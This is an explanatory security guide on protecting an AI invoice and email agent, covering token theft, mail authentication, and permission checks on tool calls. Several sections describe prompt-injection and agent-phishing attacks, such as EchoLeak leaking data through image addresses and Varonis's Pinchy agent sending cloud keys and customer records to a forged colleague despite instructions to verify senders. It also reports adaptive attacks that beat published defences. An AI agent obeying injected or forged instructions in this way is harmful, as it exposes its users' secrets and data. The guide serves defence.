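Hiding tokens from the language model isn't enough if the agent can run code. An agent that can read files on its own machine can read a token stored there, and an attacker's email may cause it to do so. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a coding agent, had a flaw of this type that could expose a project's secrets when the agent processed untrusted text. Microsoft similarly warns that OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, can download and run code from strangers while holding whatever credentials its owner has assigned to it.

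Employees' laptops are also a poor place to store credentials. Naunheim found that Microsoft's PowerShell tools on a Mac save refresh tokens where any script the user runs can silently read them. An agent that runs scripts as the user could read them too.

A credential broker is a separate program that holds all the agent's tokens, makes every API call for it, and returns only the results. An attacker who takes control of the agent can misuse the broker during the intrusion, but can't steal the tokens and use them afterward.

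The broker's own credentials can also be temporary. HashiCorp, which sells a credential vault, describes a design in which the vault creates short-lived credentials for an agent's tools and keeps each action traceable to a user. This works well for databases but helps less with Gmail, where the vault would still have to store a long-lived refresh token.

Storing many customers' tokens in one place also attracts thieves. Arcade blames the spread of the Context.ai breach on the vendor's storage of long-lived, broad tokens for many users. Arcade sells a competing way of connecting agents, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the Drift theft followed the same pattern. Before connecting an AI product, a company can ask the vendor whether each customer's tokens have a separate encryption key and whether the application's own secret is stored apart from the tokens. The invoice assistant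 is safest when it is registered in the company's tenant and runs on the company's servers, because a breach at an AI vendor then exposes no mail credentials.

### Telling an agent's actions from its user's

The use of stolen tokens is hard to detect because the thief uses an approved application in an approved way. Microsoft (2026) found that the activity often looked like normal use of the integration and didn't set off the usual sign-in warnings. This happened in the Drift case and in two later thefts from customers of the software companies Gainsight and Klue.

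Sign-in speed is a weak sign of theft when the token's legitimate user is also a program. In the campaign that Todyl studied, scripts carried out about 95% of the sign-ins, sometimes 24 of them within ten seconds. That rate would be strange for a person but perhaps not for an agent with a large backlog. In the ConnectWise case, the source address was more useful, because the backup service normally connected from private addresses inside Azure and the attacker connected from a commercial hosting company.

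#### What Microsoft's logs contain

No single Microsoft log covers the whole path from sign-in to sent message.

| Log | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-in logs | Which user or application obtained a token, for which service and from where | What anyone did with the token |
| Entra audit log | Changes to the directory, such as new secrets, grants and roles | Requests that only read data |
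| Exchange mailbox audit log | Actions in a mailbox, such as reading or sending, with the application's ID | Some actions, depending on the licence and the mailbox's settings |
| Microsoft Graph activity log | Each request to Graph, with the application, user and address | Everything, until the company sets up an export |

Entra also divides its sign-in records into separate lists. An agent that acts as itself appears under service principal sign-ins, and one that renews a user's token appears under non-interactive sign-ins. An administrator who opens only the list of interactive sign-ins may see neither. Entra keeps these records for only seven days with a free licence and 30 days with a premium one.

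In the ConnectWise investigation, according to IntelFusions, requests that read the directory through Graph left no audit trail, so the absence of visible theft didn't prove that nothing was taken. The Graph activity log would have recorded those requests, but only for companies that had already turned it on and paid for the required premium licence.

Google Workspace's OAuth log records which applications users have authorised. Trend Micro notes that many subscriptions keep this log for six months. Vercel published the client ID of Context.ai's application so that other administrators could search for it.

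None of these logs records why an agent made a request. To find out, the company needs the agent's own log, which should record, for each tool call, the time, the person or event that started the task, and the messages the agent had read. The company should keep this log somewhere the agent can't change it.

#### Reading one suspicious email

Suppose a supplier phones to ask about a message it received from the clerk's address at 02:14, which asks for a refund to a new bank account. The clerk denies writing it. The invoice assistant can't send mail, but the clerk also uses a personal email agent that can. An investigator finds these records:

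| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange mailbox audit log | User | The clerk |
| Exchange mailbox audit log | Application ID | The personal email agent |
| Exchange mailbox audit log | Address | A hosting company |
| Exchange mailbox audit log | Token ID | Ends in 7F3 |
| Entra sign-in log | Sign-in with the same token ID | Non-interactive, at 02:11, from the same address |
| The agent's own log | Tool calls between 02:00 and 02:30 | None |

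The user field shows only whose authority the sender used. A security dashboard that displayed nothing else would make the clerk look like the sender. The application ID shows that the message didn't come from Outlook, so the sender was either the agent or someone with the agent's credentials.

The token ID links the message to a sign-in three minutes earlier, when something renewed the clerk's access without the clerk present. That alone is normal for an agent that works overnight. The IP address is more suspicious, but the vendor may have moved its servers, so the investigator should ask the vendor.

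The agent's own log, if it is complete, shows whether the agent or someone else used its token. The agent made no tool call at 02:14, so someone else probably used the token. The company should withdraw the agent's access immediately and warn the vendor, because whoever has this token may also have other customers' tokens.

If the agent's log contained a matching call from the vendor's usual address, the token was probably not stolen. The investigator would then check the last few messages the agent processed before the call for an injected instruction. Replacing the token would not help in that case, since the agent could make the same mistake with the new one.

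### Withdrawing access in the right order

The order of the steps matters because a thief who still has one working credential may be able to use it to replace the others.

1. **Disable the application.** In Entra, the administrator opens the application's entry and turns off sign-in, or disables the agent identity. If the thief may have the blueprint's credential, the administrator should disable the whole blueprint. In Google Workspace, the administrator blocks the client ID.
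2. **Revoke its grants and refresh tokens.** Otherwise a stolen refresh token could work again when the company turns the application back on. Any role that the application holds in Exchange needs separate removal.
3. **Cut off live access tokens, or wait for them to expire.** Disabling an application stops new tokens but may not stop the ones it already has.
4. **Replace every secret that the thief could have read.** This includes passwords and keys in emails, attachments and connected files.

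Huntress advised ConnectWise's customers to disable the backup application but not delete it. Deleting it removes the consent, so an administrator would have to approve the application again later. Disabling it paused backups but left existing ones intact. Huntress also advised against turning the application back on until ConnectWise confirmed that it had reset every credential. Customers could not reset the credential themselves because it was in ConnectWise's own tenant. Zorz (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*, reports that ConnectWise suspended the whole service.

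For the third step, Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets its services reject a user's token, usually within 15 minutes of certain events. These events include an administrator revoking all of the user's sessions, but not disabling the application. The administrator should therefore revoke the clerk's sessions too, though the clerk will then have to sign in again everywhere. Tokens that use this system can last up to 28 hours if nobody revokes them. For applications that act as themselves, Microsoft has limited the system mainly to a company's own applications. If such an application comes from an outside vendor, the company should expect a stolen access token to work until it expires, and should review what happened in the mailbox during that time.

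Replacing secrets comes last because a thief who can still read the mailbox may see the new ones arrive. Companies are also most likely to skip this step. The Drift attacker searched stolen records for secrets, and an accounts-payable mailbox may contain logins for suppliers' portals and passwords for encrypted invoices. Ordinary scanning tools look for fixed patterns and miss a password in the middle of a sentence. *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that uses AI to find credentials in emails, documents and screenshots. A secret remains dangerous even after the company deletes the account or project that contained it, so Vercel told its customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting anything.

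The company also has to look for access that the thief added. IntelFusions recommends checking every application in the tenant for new secrets and certificates, starting with security and management tools. For Entra agents, the company should check the blueprint, since Compass Security (2026) could not add credentials directly to an agent identity.

### Why a new password may not be enough

Changing the clerk's password doesn't affect an agent that acts under its own identity, because the agent never depended on that password. If the agent acts on the clerk's behalf, the effect depends on the provider.

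In Entra, a password change doesn't cancel the refresh tokens of a server-based application with its own credential, and most AI integrations are of this kind. An administrator has to revoke these tokens. Google cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes when the user changes their password, but not those that cover only other services, such as Drive. Trend Micro's statement that OAuth tokens remain valid after a password change is therefore too broad for Gmail, though correct for many other grants.

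A thief may also have found another way in. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises a Huntress investigation of a campaign that compromised 97 Microsoft 365 accounts between July and September 2026. The attackers replayed stolen tokens, then registered at least 48 devices of their own and replaced some users' multi-factor methods. A password reset does not remove those devices or the replacement methods. After the administrator has disabled the application and removed any unfamiliar devices, the clerk should still change the password if the thief could have learned it.

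## How can an agent tell a genuine instruction from a forged one?

An agent can't reliably recognise a forged instruction by reading it, so the company has to verify instructions outside the model. It must check whether the message came from the person it names and whether that person may order the action. Mail servers can partly verify the sender, but they have no information about authority, and a genuine email can still contain a request its author has no right to make.

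### How mail servers check a sender

Email originally had no check on the sender's address, so anyone could put any address in the From line. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, now let the receiving server test it. All three rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice from billing@supplier.example:

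1. The supplier's server connects to the company's server and gives a return address for failed deliveries, which readers normally don't see.
2. The company's server runs the SPF check (Sender Policy Framework). It looks up the return address's domain, finds the owner's list of servers that may send its mail, and checks that the connecting server is on the list.
3. It runs the DKIM check (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The supplier's server has signed the body and some of the headers with a private key. The company's server fetches the matching public key from the signing domain's records and confirms that nobody has changed the signed parts.
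4. It runs the DMARC check (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance). It compares the domain in the From line, which readers do see, with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM. At least one of them must match.
5. If neither matches, it looks up what the owner of the From domain wants receivers to do, which may be to take no action, quarantine the message or reject it.

Without DMARC, an attacker could pass SPF and DKIM using their own domain while showing the supplier's domain in the From line.

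A DMARC pass shows that the message came through a server the domain's owner has authorised, or that it carries the domain's signature. This identifies an organisation's mail system but not a person. It also doesn't cover the display name, which a sender can set to any name, including a chief executive's. A failure doesn't prove forgery, because a server that automatically forwards a genuine message usually isn't on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature.

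### Forged mail that still arrives

An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox sends mail through the supplier's real server, so the message passes all three checks. It may also continue an existing conversation about a real invoice.

An attacker can also register a look-alike domain and publish correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it. Mail from that domain then passes the checks because it really did come from the domain it claims. In September 2026, Microsoft described a campaign of more than a million emails, sent between 3 and 5 August, that impersonated chief executives and other senior managers. The emails asked accounts-payable staff at the executives' companies to pay nearly $50,000 for a ServiceNow software subscription. They showed the executive's name as the display name but came from addresses at unrelated domains. They also included a fake invoice and a fake earlier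 conversation with ServiceNow's president below the request. The attacker had registered a ServiceNow look-alike domain on 31 July and used it for the contact address on the invoice, so an employee who wrote to that address to check the invoice would have reached the attacker.

Some forged mail fails the checks and still reaches the inbox. In January 2026, Microsoft described attacks in which messages seem to come from inside the target company. The companies at risk route incoming mail through their own server or an outside filtering service before it reaches Microsoft 365, and don't strictly enforce protections against forged senders. In one of Microsoft's examples, the headers recorded failures for both SPF and DMARC, but the mail system took no action because of the routing. In another, a message to an accounting department used the department's own address as the sender and the chief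 executive's name as the display name. It contained an invoice for $9,860, a tax form and a fake bank letter.

Microsoft recommends setting the DMARC policy to "reject", using a strict SPF policy and carefully configuring any service that incoming mail passes through. This routing problem does not affect companies whose incoming mail goes directly to Microsoft 365.

An agent that trusted every message from the company's own domain would therefore have accepted some of these forgeries. An ordinary program, not the model, should read the authentication result and compare the sender's exact address with the supplier's record. It should use only the result that the company's own mail server added, because an attacker can write a false one into the message. The program can then give the model a label, such as "unknown sender", that the text of the email can't change.

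### Why message text is data, whoever wrote it

The assistant should treat the text of every email, file and calendar entry as data, even when the sender is genuine. It can use that data to carry out a task it already has, but it shouldn't take new tasks from it. For example, the assistant may quote a supplier's new reference number in a reply the company has asked it to draft, but it shouldn't send out other suppliers' invoices, because nobody with authority has asked it to.

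An agent can't reliably decide which text to trust by its author, although that would be simpler, because the author is often unclear. A colleague may forward a stranger's email that contains instructions. Several people may have edited a shared file, and outsiders can send calendar invitations that appear beside internal meetings. Even an email that a colleague wrote may be meant for someone other than the agent, such as a clerk who is asked to "please pay this today" and can judge whether to do so.

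EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an assistant can treat text in an email as an instruction. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and disclosed it that June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how it worked in *EchoLeak*. An outsider emailed an employee, and Copilot retrieved the email later when the employee asked about internal matters. Text in the email led Copilot to put confidential information in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

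Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a request to its human recipient. Checking the sender wouldn't have helped, since the attack didn't need a false address. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attack got the data out through the displayed answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

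### Pinchy, an agent that trusted a colleague

EchoLeak relied on hidden instructions, but an attacker can also pose as a colleague and send the agent an ordinary request. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the data-security company Varonis describes its test of this approach. Its researchers built an email agent called Pinchy on OpenClaw and connected it to a Gmail inbox in a Google Workspace tenant. They filled the inbox with realistic but invented material, including cloud access keys, customer records and conversations with colleagues.

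Pinchy consisted of two agents. One read each incoming email and planned a response, and the other carried out the plan using a browser, a command line and Google's APIs. The researchers ran it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They also tried a generic set of instructions that covered only productivity and a strict set that added directions to watch for phishing and verify senders before acting on requests.

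| False email | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", the team lead, needs access to a test system during an outage | Pinchy sent cloud keys, database passwords and server logins | The same |
| A colleague working from home needs the latest customer export | Pinchy sent the records of 247 business customers | The same |
| A holiday gift card is waiting on a website | Pinchy opened the site and entered invented details before recognising the fraud | Pinchy blocked it |
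| A timesheet application needs access to Google | Pinchy investigated and stopped before giving consent | The same |

The email from "Dan" came from an outside Gmail account, so comparing the sender's address with the real Dan's would have exposed the forgery. Pinchy had instructions to verify identities but put the supposed emergency first, and it acknowledged the mistake afterwards in its reasoning.

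In the timesheet test, Pinchy did better than many people would. It extracted the address where Google would redirect the browser after consent, visited the site and judged it suspicious. Varonis concludes that agents are good at spotting the technical signs of phishing but poor at spotting the social ones, because they don't know how their colleagues normally behave. Four scenarios can't establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better. The tests do show that telling an agent to verify senders doesn't mean the senders have been verified.

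Varonis distinguishes this kind of deception, which it calls agent phishing, from prompt injection. The boundary is blurred, because a forged request for credentials also contains an instruction. But a filter that searches for manipulative text may not flag a polite request for a customer list, so a company has to verify who is asking.

### How well filters recognise injected instructions

The best public evidence about email comes from *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a competition to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. Participants could attack only by sending an email to the assistant's user. A successful email had to reach the model, get past any detectors, and cause the assistant to send the right text to the right address. Participants knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked.

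In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first round succeeded completely, but many teams that kept trying eventually succeeded. In one scenario, participants had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. When the assistant used the stronger of the two models, 60% of the teams that faced a text classifier eventually beat it, and 17% of those that faced all the defences together beat them.

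The organisers later ran the detectors on every attack that had made the assistant use its sending tool:

| Detector | What it examines | Caught, first round | Caught, second round | Average failed attempts before a team's first success, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The wording of the email | 60.4% | 42.5% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | Changes inside a model as it reads the email | 76.1% | 89.6% | 159 |
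| Judge | A language model's opinion of the email | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 |

A combination of detectors caught 99.8% of the first-round attacks. The organisers strengthened all the defences for the second round, and nobody got past all of them combined on the stronger model.

An instruction's wording is weak evidence of whether it is genuine, because real business email is full of instructions. One successful entry was a casual note from a supposed friend, asking for a confirmation email that the boss was waiting for. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future detectors should consider whom an instruction addresses, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action.

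Filters also stop genuine mail. The organisers set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. At a rate just below that limit, a filter on an accounts-payable mailbox receiving 1,000 messages a month would raise almost 50 false alarms. A company can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for flagging mail, but the filter may then miss more attacks.

#### Attackers who adapt

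A defence can look strong because its developers tested it only on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences were for prompt injection, and others were for attempts by users to make a model break its rules. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

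One of these defences, spotlighting, marks text so the model can tell outside material from the user's request. Reddy and Gujral recommend similar marking for Copilot. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, ready-made attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording raised the success rate above 95%. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so these results apply to a determined attacker rather than the average fraudulent email.

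Later experiments showed the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks against several defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that kept revising its attempts to extract secrets from a model. The agent eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before it reached the user, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The invoice assistant can use such a check to block responses that contain known passwords, but deciding whether a new bank account is genuine is harder than searching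 for a known secret.

#### Models tested in late 2026

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, collects successful attacks from public competitions and replays them against models in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

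| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested without its protections specific to prompt injection, so small differences between the companies' results mean little.

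A low score also applies only to the attacks tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported an earlier result of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic later reported 4.8%, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios were added. Other testing conditions may also have changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

Persistent attackers still often succeed in some settings. Anthropic reports a coding test in which an automated attacker, which had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, had 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios, or in 18 when Anthropic turned on its detectors for injected text. Against Claude Sonnet 5 without the detectors, it succeeded in only seven, so the most capable model is not always the hardest to mislead.

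Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers don't usually know the exact deployment and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. But anyone can email an accounts-payable mailbox repeatedly.

Companies may also choose cheaper models for routine email. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, several of them small or older, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and only 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's score for useful work fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present, so an attacker can disrupt an agent without gaining control of it.

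These results justify using a resistant model and a good filter, but not relying on either to determine who has authority. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injected instructions. If Astra resisted email attacks at the same rate, about two in every 1,000 would succeed, and one might be enough to redirect a large payment.

### Taking orders only through a signed-in channel

A company can avoid guessing which instructions are genuine by separating the channel for orders from the channel for data. The invoice assistant could take orders only on its own web page, where Entra has identified the clerk. The program around the model records each order with the clerk's ID from the access token, and nothing in an email can create such a record.

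An incoming email can still trigger a task that the company has defined in advance. For example, the arrival of an invoice can trigger the task "match each new invoice to a purchase order and draft a reply". The email supplies an amount, a date and an order number, but it can't add steps to the task.

A company that uses Slack or Teams could also accept instructions there, because those services attach a signed-in account to each message. Varonis recommends limiting the data an agent can reach according to what triggered the task. For example, an agent might be allowed to search the customer database when the user messages it directly, but not when the task came from an outside email. This limit would have stopped Pinchy from exporting the customer list, however convincing the request was.

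The separation makes the assistant somewhat less convenient to use. A manager who is used to forwarding an email with "deal with this" written above it has to open the assistant's page and choose a task there instead. If the manager pastes the email into the page, the pasted text is still data, so the program should put it in a separate field from the instruction, although the model may still confuse the two.

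A signed-in channel also fails if a thief steals the clerk's session, for example through device-code phishing. The thief can then give any order the clerk could, so the clerk's account alone shouldn't be enough to order the most damaging actions.

### A list of who may order what

Signing in proves who the clerk is but not what the clerk may request. The company needs a short list that an ordinary program can apply:

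| Action | Who may order it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply about an invoice | Any accounts-payable clerk, or the standing task for new invoices | The assistant's page or the mailbox trigger |
| Search for a supplier's past invoices | Any accounts-payable clerk | The assistant's page |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The finance manager, after confirmation with the supplier | The finance system, which the assistant cannot change |
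| Change the assistant's standing instructions | A named administrator | The administration page |
| Send passwords to an outside address | Nobody | Nowhere |

The measure in the last row would have protected the credentials in Pinchy's mailbox even if the real Dan had asked for them. Some orders are wrong no matter who gives them, so the company doesn't need to verify who sent them.

The program compares each proposed tool call with the list and refuses any call that lacks a suitable order. It is still useful to include the same rules in the model's instructions. Varonis found that a section on email safety helped in the gift-card test, and it recommends controlling changes to the instruction file as carefully as changes to an access policy. But Pinchy broke its rules twice after reading them, so a program has to enforce the important ones.

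Someone has to update the list when staff change jobs. A list of five actions is manageable, and the invoice assistant doesn't need many more.

### Confirmation through a second channel

Some requests have to come from outside the company, such as those from suppliers, who have no account on the assistant's page. The company can confirm these requests by contacting the supposed sender through a second channel that the attacker probably doesn't control.

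The clerk should verify the request by calling a number that the company recorded before the request arrived. Replying to the email doesn't verify it, because a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox will answer. The phone number in the email isn't reliable either. In the ServiceNow campaign, the contact address on the invoice led to the attacker.

The supplier should state the new account number during the call, and the clerk should compare it with the email. If the clerk only asks "Did you send us new bank details?", the supplier may truthfully say yes even though an attacker has changed the account number in the message. The clerk also shouldn't read the number aloud and ask the supplier to confirm it, because a busy person may agree without checking.

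The agent shouldn't choose the phone number or decide whether the call succeeded, because an injected instruction could lead it to take the number from the email or report a confirmation that never happened. The finance system can show the recorded number, and the clerk can enter the result there.

The telephone number on file is reliable only if the last change to it was genuine. An attacker could send notice of a new number, wait a month and then send new bank details. Changes to contact details therefore need the same confirmation as changes to bank details, using the old number or another known contact.

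Calls take too long to make for every invoice, but a company can make them for rare changes where a mistake would be costly, such as adding or changing a supplier's bank account. Varonis suggests human approval for credentials, financial requests and a first message to an unfamiliar address. Approval on a screen doesn't replace a call, however, because the clerk may know no more about the request's origin than the agent does.

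### Signed requests

A digital signature can tie an order to a particular person and to its exact contents. Suppose the finance manager has a private key in a hardware device, and the finance system already has the matching public key. When the manager orders a change, the device signs a record like this:

```json
{
  "action": "change_bank_details",
  "supplier": "S-1042",
  "new_account_ending": "4471",
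  "ordered_by": "finance-manager",
  "expires": "2026-12-08T17:00:00Z",
  "order_id": "8f21c6"
}
```

The finance system checks the signature, the expiry time and the list of who may order what. It also rejects any order whose ID has already been used, so nobody can resubmit a valid order. If an attacker changes one digit of the account number, the signature no longer matches. A real order should contain the full account number, because two accounts can share their last four digits.

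A thief who takes over a supplier employee's mailbox can't sign emails with the employee's personal key if that key stays on a separate device. DKIM doesn't offer this protection because it signs mail on behalf of a domain, so the supplier's server adds a valid signature to the thief's emails as well as the employee's.

S/MIME, an established standard for signed email, allows a similar check between companies. The supplier's employee signs with a personal certificate, and the company checks that certificate against the one it recorded earlier. Few small suppliers are likely to set this up for one customer, so a phone call is usually more practical. Signed requests suit a company's own systems and a few large suppliers that exchange many orders with it.

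A signature proves that someone used the key on this record, but not that the person understood the record or had true information. If a forged email convinces the finance manager, the manager will put a valid signature on a fraudulent change. The device or page should therefore show the full account number before the manager signs, and the supplier still has to confirm it.

### A supplier changes its bank details

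The accounts-payable mailbox receives an email from a supplier that the company has paid for six years. The supplier says it has changed banks, gives a new account number and asks for confirmation before Friday's payment. The email includes an open invoice with the correct order number.

The assistant reads the email and recognises a request to change bank details. It can record the request for the clerk, with a link to the original message, but it shouldn't draft a reply that accepts the new account. A program checks the sender's address and authentication result. The email might be genuine, or it might come from a look-alike domain or the supplier's hijacked mailbox.

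| Check | Look-alike domain | Hijacked mailbox | Genuine request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pass DMARC? | Probably | Yes | Usually |
| Does the address match the supplier's record? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May an email change bank details? | No | No | No |
| Does the supplier confirm the number by phone? | No | No | Yes |

Checking the message against the supplier's record exposes the look-alike domain, but only the call exposes the hijacked mailbox. The thief may have the real correspondence, signature block and invoice, so nothing in the message distinguishes it from one the supplier sent.

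The clerk calls the number on file and asks the supplier for its current account number. If that matches the account number in the email, the finance manager makes the change in the finance system. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the clerk should warn it that someone may be reading its mail, and should look for other recent messages from the same address.

The assistant might fail to recognise the request. A forged invoice may contain a new account number without mentioning any change, or hidden text may cause the assistant to describe the email as routine. The company can guard against this by always paying the account in its own records rather than the one on the invoice. The assistant's mistake then can't redirect the payment by itself, although a misleading draft could still persuade a person to change the record.

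The call can also fail if an employee of the supplier is part of the fraud or an attacker has redirected the supplier's phone line. Those attacks take more work than sending an email. For an unusually large payment, the company can ask a second known contact at the supplier to confirm the number.

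## Can access be fitted to each task while the agent works?

A program outside the model can fit an agent's access to its current task by checking every tool call against rules for that task before the call runs. The check works well for exact values, such as a recipient or an amount, and poorly for the wording of an email. Someone or something has to turn the user's request into correct rules, which is harder than enforcing them.

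Fixed scopes can't fit access to each task, because they leave out details such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that narrower scopes wouldn't help much, because nobody can define one for every combination of amount and recipient. Some values also don't exist yet when the user gives permission. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the amount depends on the balance the card company reports later.

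A general limit isn't enough either. If a company caps payments at $500, an agent that was told to pay $100 could still pay $499. The company needs both the cap, which applies to every task, and a separate rule for the $100 payment.

### Checking each tool call

Each tool call has a name and arguments that an ordinary program can read. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends authorising every call against a written policy before it runs, and passing along the identities of the agent and the user who started the task.

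The checker needs the task, the call's arguments and the provenance of the content that prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues recommend consulting two records together, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it may go. Suppose the invoice assistant tries to draft a reply to an unfamiliar address. The delegation record shows that the clerk ordered a reply to this invoice. The provenance record shows that the address came from the email body, not the supplier's record, so the checker should refuse the call.

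A checker protects only the calls that pass through it, so it should hold the access token itself, as a credential broker does.

### Rules written for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checker whose rules change with the task. In the version they published in May 2026, it works like this:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules for the task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on its arguments.
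2. An ordinary program compares every tool call with the rules. It applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so injected text in the result can't influence this decision. If a change seems necessary, a model then reads the result and proposes new rules.
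4. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, compares the old rules with the new ones. If P is the old policy, P′ the new one, and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

In simplified notation, the invoice assistant's rules might look like this:

```
allow  read_message   when { mailbox == "accounts-payable" }
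allow  look_up_order  when { order_number match "PO-[0-9]+" }
allow  create_draft   when { in_reply_to == "invoice-8841"
                             and to == "billing@supplier.example" }
forbid send_message
```

Progent already blocks any action that no rule allows, but a model could later propose a rule that allows sending, and a tired clerk could approve it. The last line still applies in that case if the company has put it in a separate, fixed policy that the rules for a task can't override.

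After the assistant has read the invoice, an update can narrow the second rule to one order number. The update needs no approval because it removes permissions. But a false invoice could supply another supplier's order number, so the lookup tool should also check that the order belongs to the sender.

Shi and colleagues give a harder example, in which a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs new permissions to read mail and post to Slack. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both the legitimate request and the attack arrive by email, and only the approval step separates them. The invoice assistant avoids this problem because its task never changes. The company can write the rules once, by hand, and have a program fill in the message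 ID and address for each invoice.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

A simpler approach is to hide tools that the agent doesn't currently need. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tries to balance two risks, that an agent keeps permissions it doesn't need and that it fails to use a tool it does need. It limits which tools the agent can see at each step. The invoice assistant might see only reading tools while it studies an invoice, and the drafting tool only after it has found the matching order.

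Filtering alone doesn't limit how the agent uses the tools it can see. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a basic filter that chose tools once, before the task began. The filter stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate work, because it had to either remove a tool or allow every use of it. Filtering at each step is more precise, but an agent that can see a drafting tool can still enter any recipient unless something also checks the arguments.

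### Permissions derived from the request

Sharma and colleagues want the services themselves to work out what a request permits. In their system, PAuth, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it. The agent passes it to the card company and the bank.
2. Each service has its own language model translate the request into a short program in a restricted language. This model reads no outside content, so an injected instruction can't reach it.
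3. The bank extracts from that program the one call it should expect, which is a payment to the card account of a quarter of the reported balance, if the balance is over $1,000.
4. The card company reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed envelope, a record that contains the value and how it came about.
5. The bank checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000 and divides by four. It accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, the bank asks the user.

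The user approves one sentence without having to check the balance or do the division. A misled agent can't change the amount, because it can't forge the card company's signature.

PAuth suits payments better than correspondence. It treats any text a model writes as unpredictable, and a service prompts the user about every call that contains an unpredictable value. The invoice assistant writes the body of each reply, so the clerk would probably have to answer a prompt about every draft.

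Microsoft and Google would also have to build PAuth into their services. Until they do, a company could run its own proxy that checks each call and then uses an ordinary OAuth token, but security would depend on that proxy. Every service involved also receives the full text of the request, which may reveal more to a supplier's system than the clerk intended.

### Following information from source to destination

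In mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that neither users nor agents can change. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this to agents with a system called SEAgent. An administrator gives each agent, tool and database fixed labels. SEAgent records the path information takes between them, and its rules allow the path, block it or require the user's approval.

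A rule on the whole path helps with confused deputies, such as a finance agent that receives an attacker's payment request through the invoice assistant. The rule can block the payment because the request began with a stranger's message. SEAgent also follows paths across several rounds of conversation, so an attacker can't get around the rule by waiting until the next request.

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, control the movement of data more closely. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL uses the user's trusted request to work out the steps of a task and which results feed into each step. Untrusted data can't change those steps. The invoice assistant's plan might be to read the invoice, find the order number, look up the order and draft a reply to the sender. An injected instruction to forward ten invoices has no effect because the plan contains no such step. The email can still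 supply a false order number because the plan takes that number from the email.

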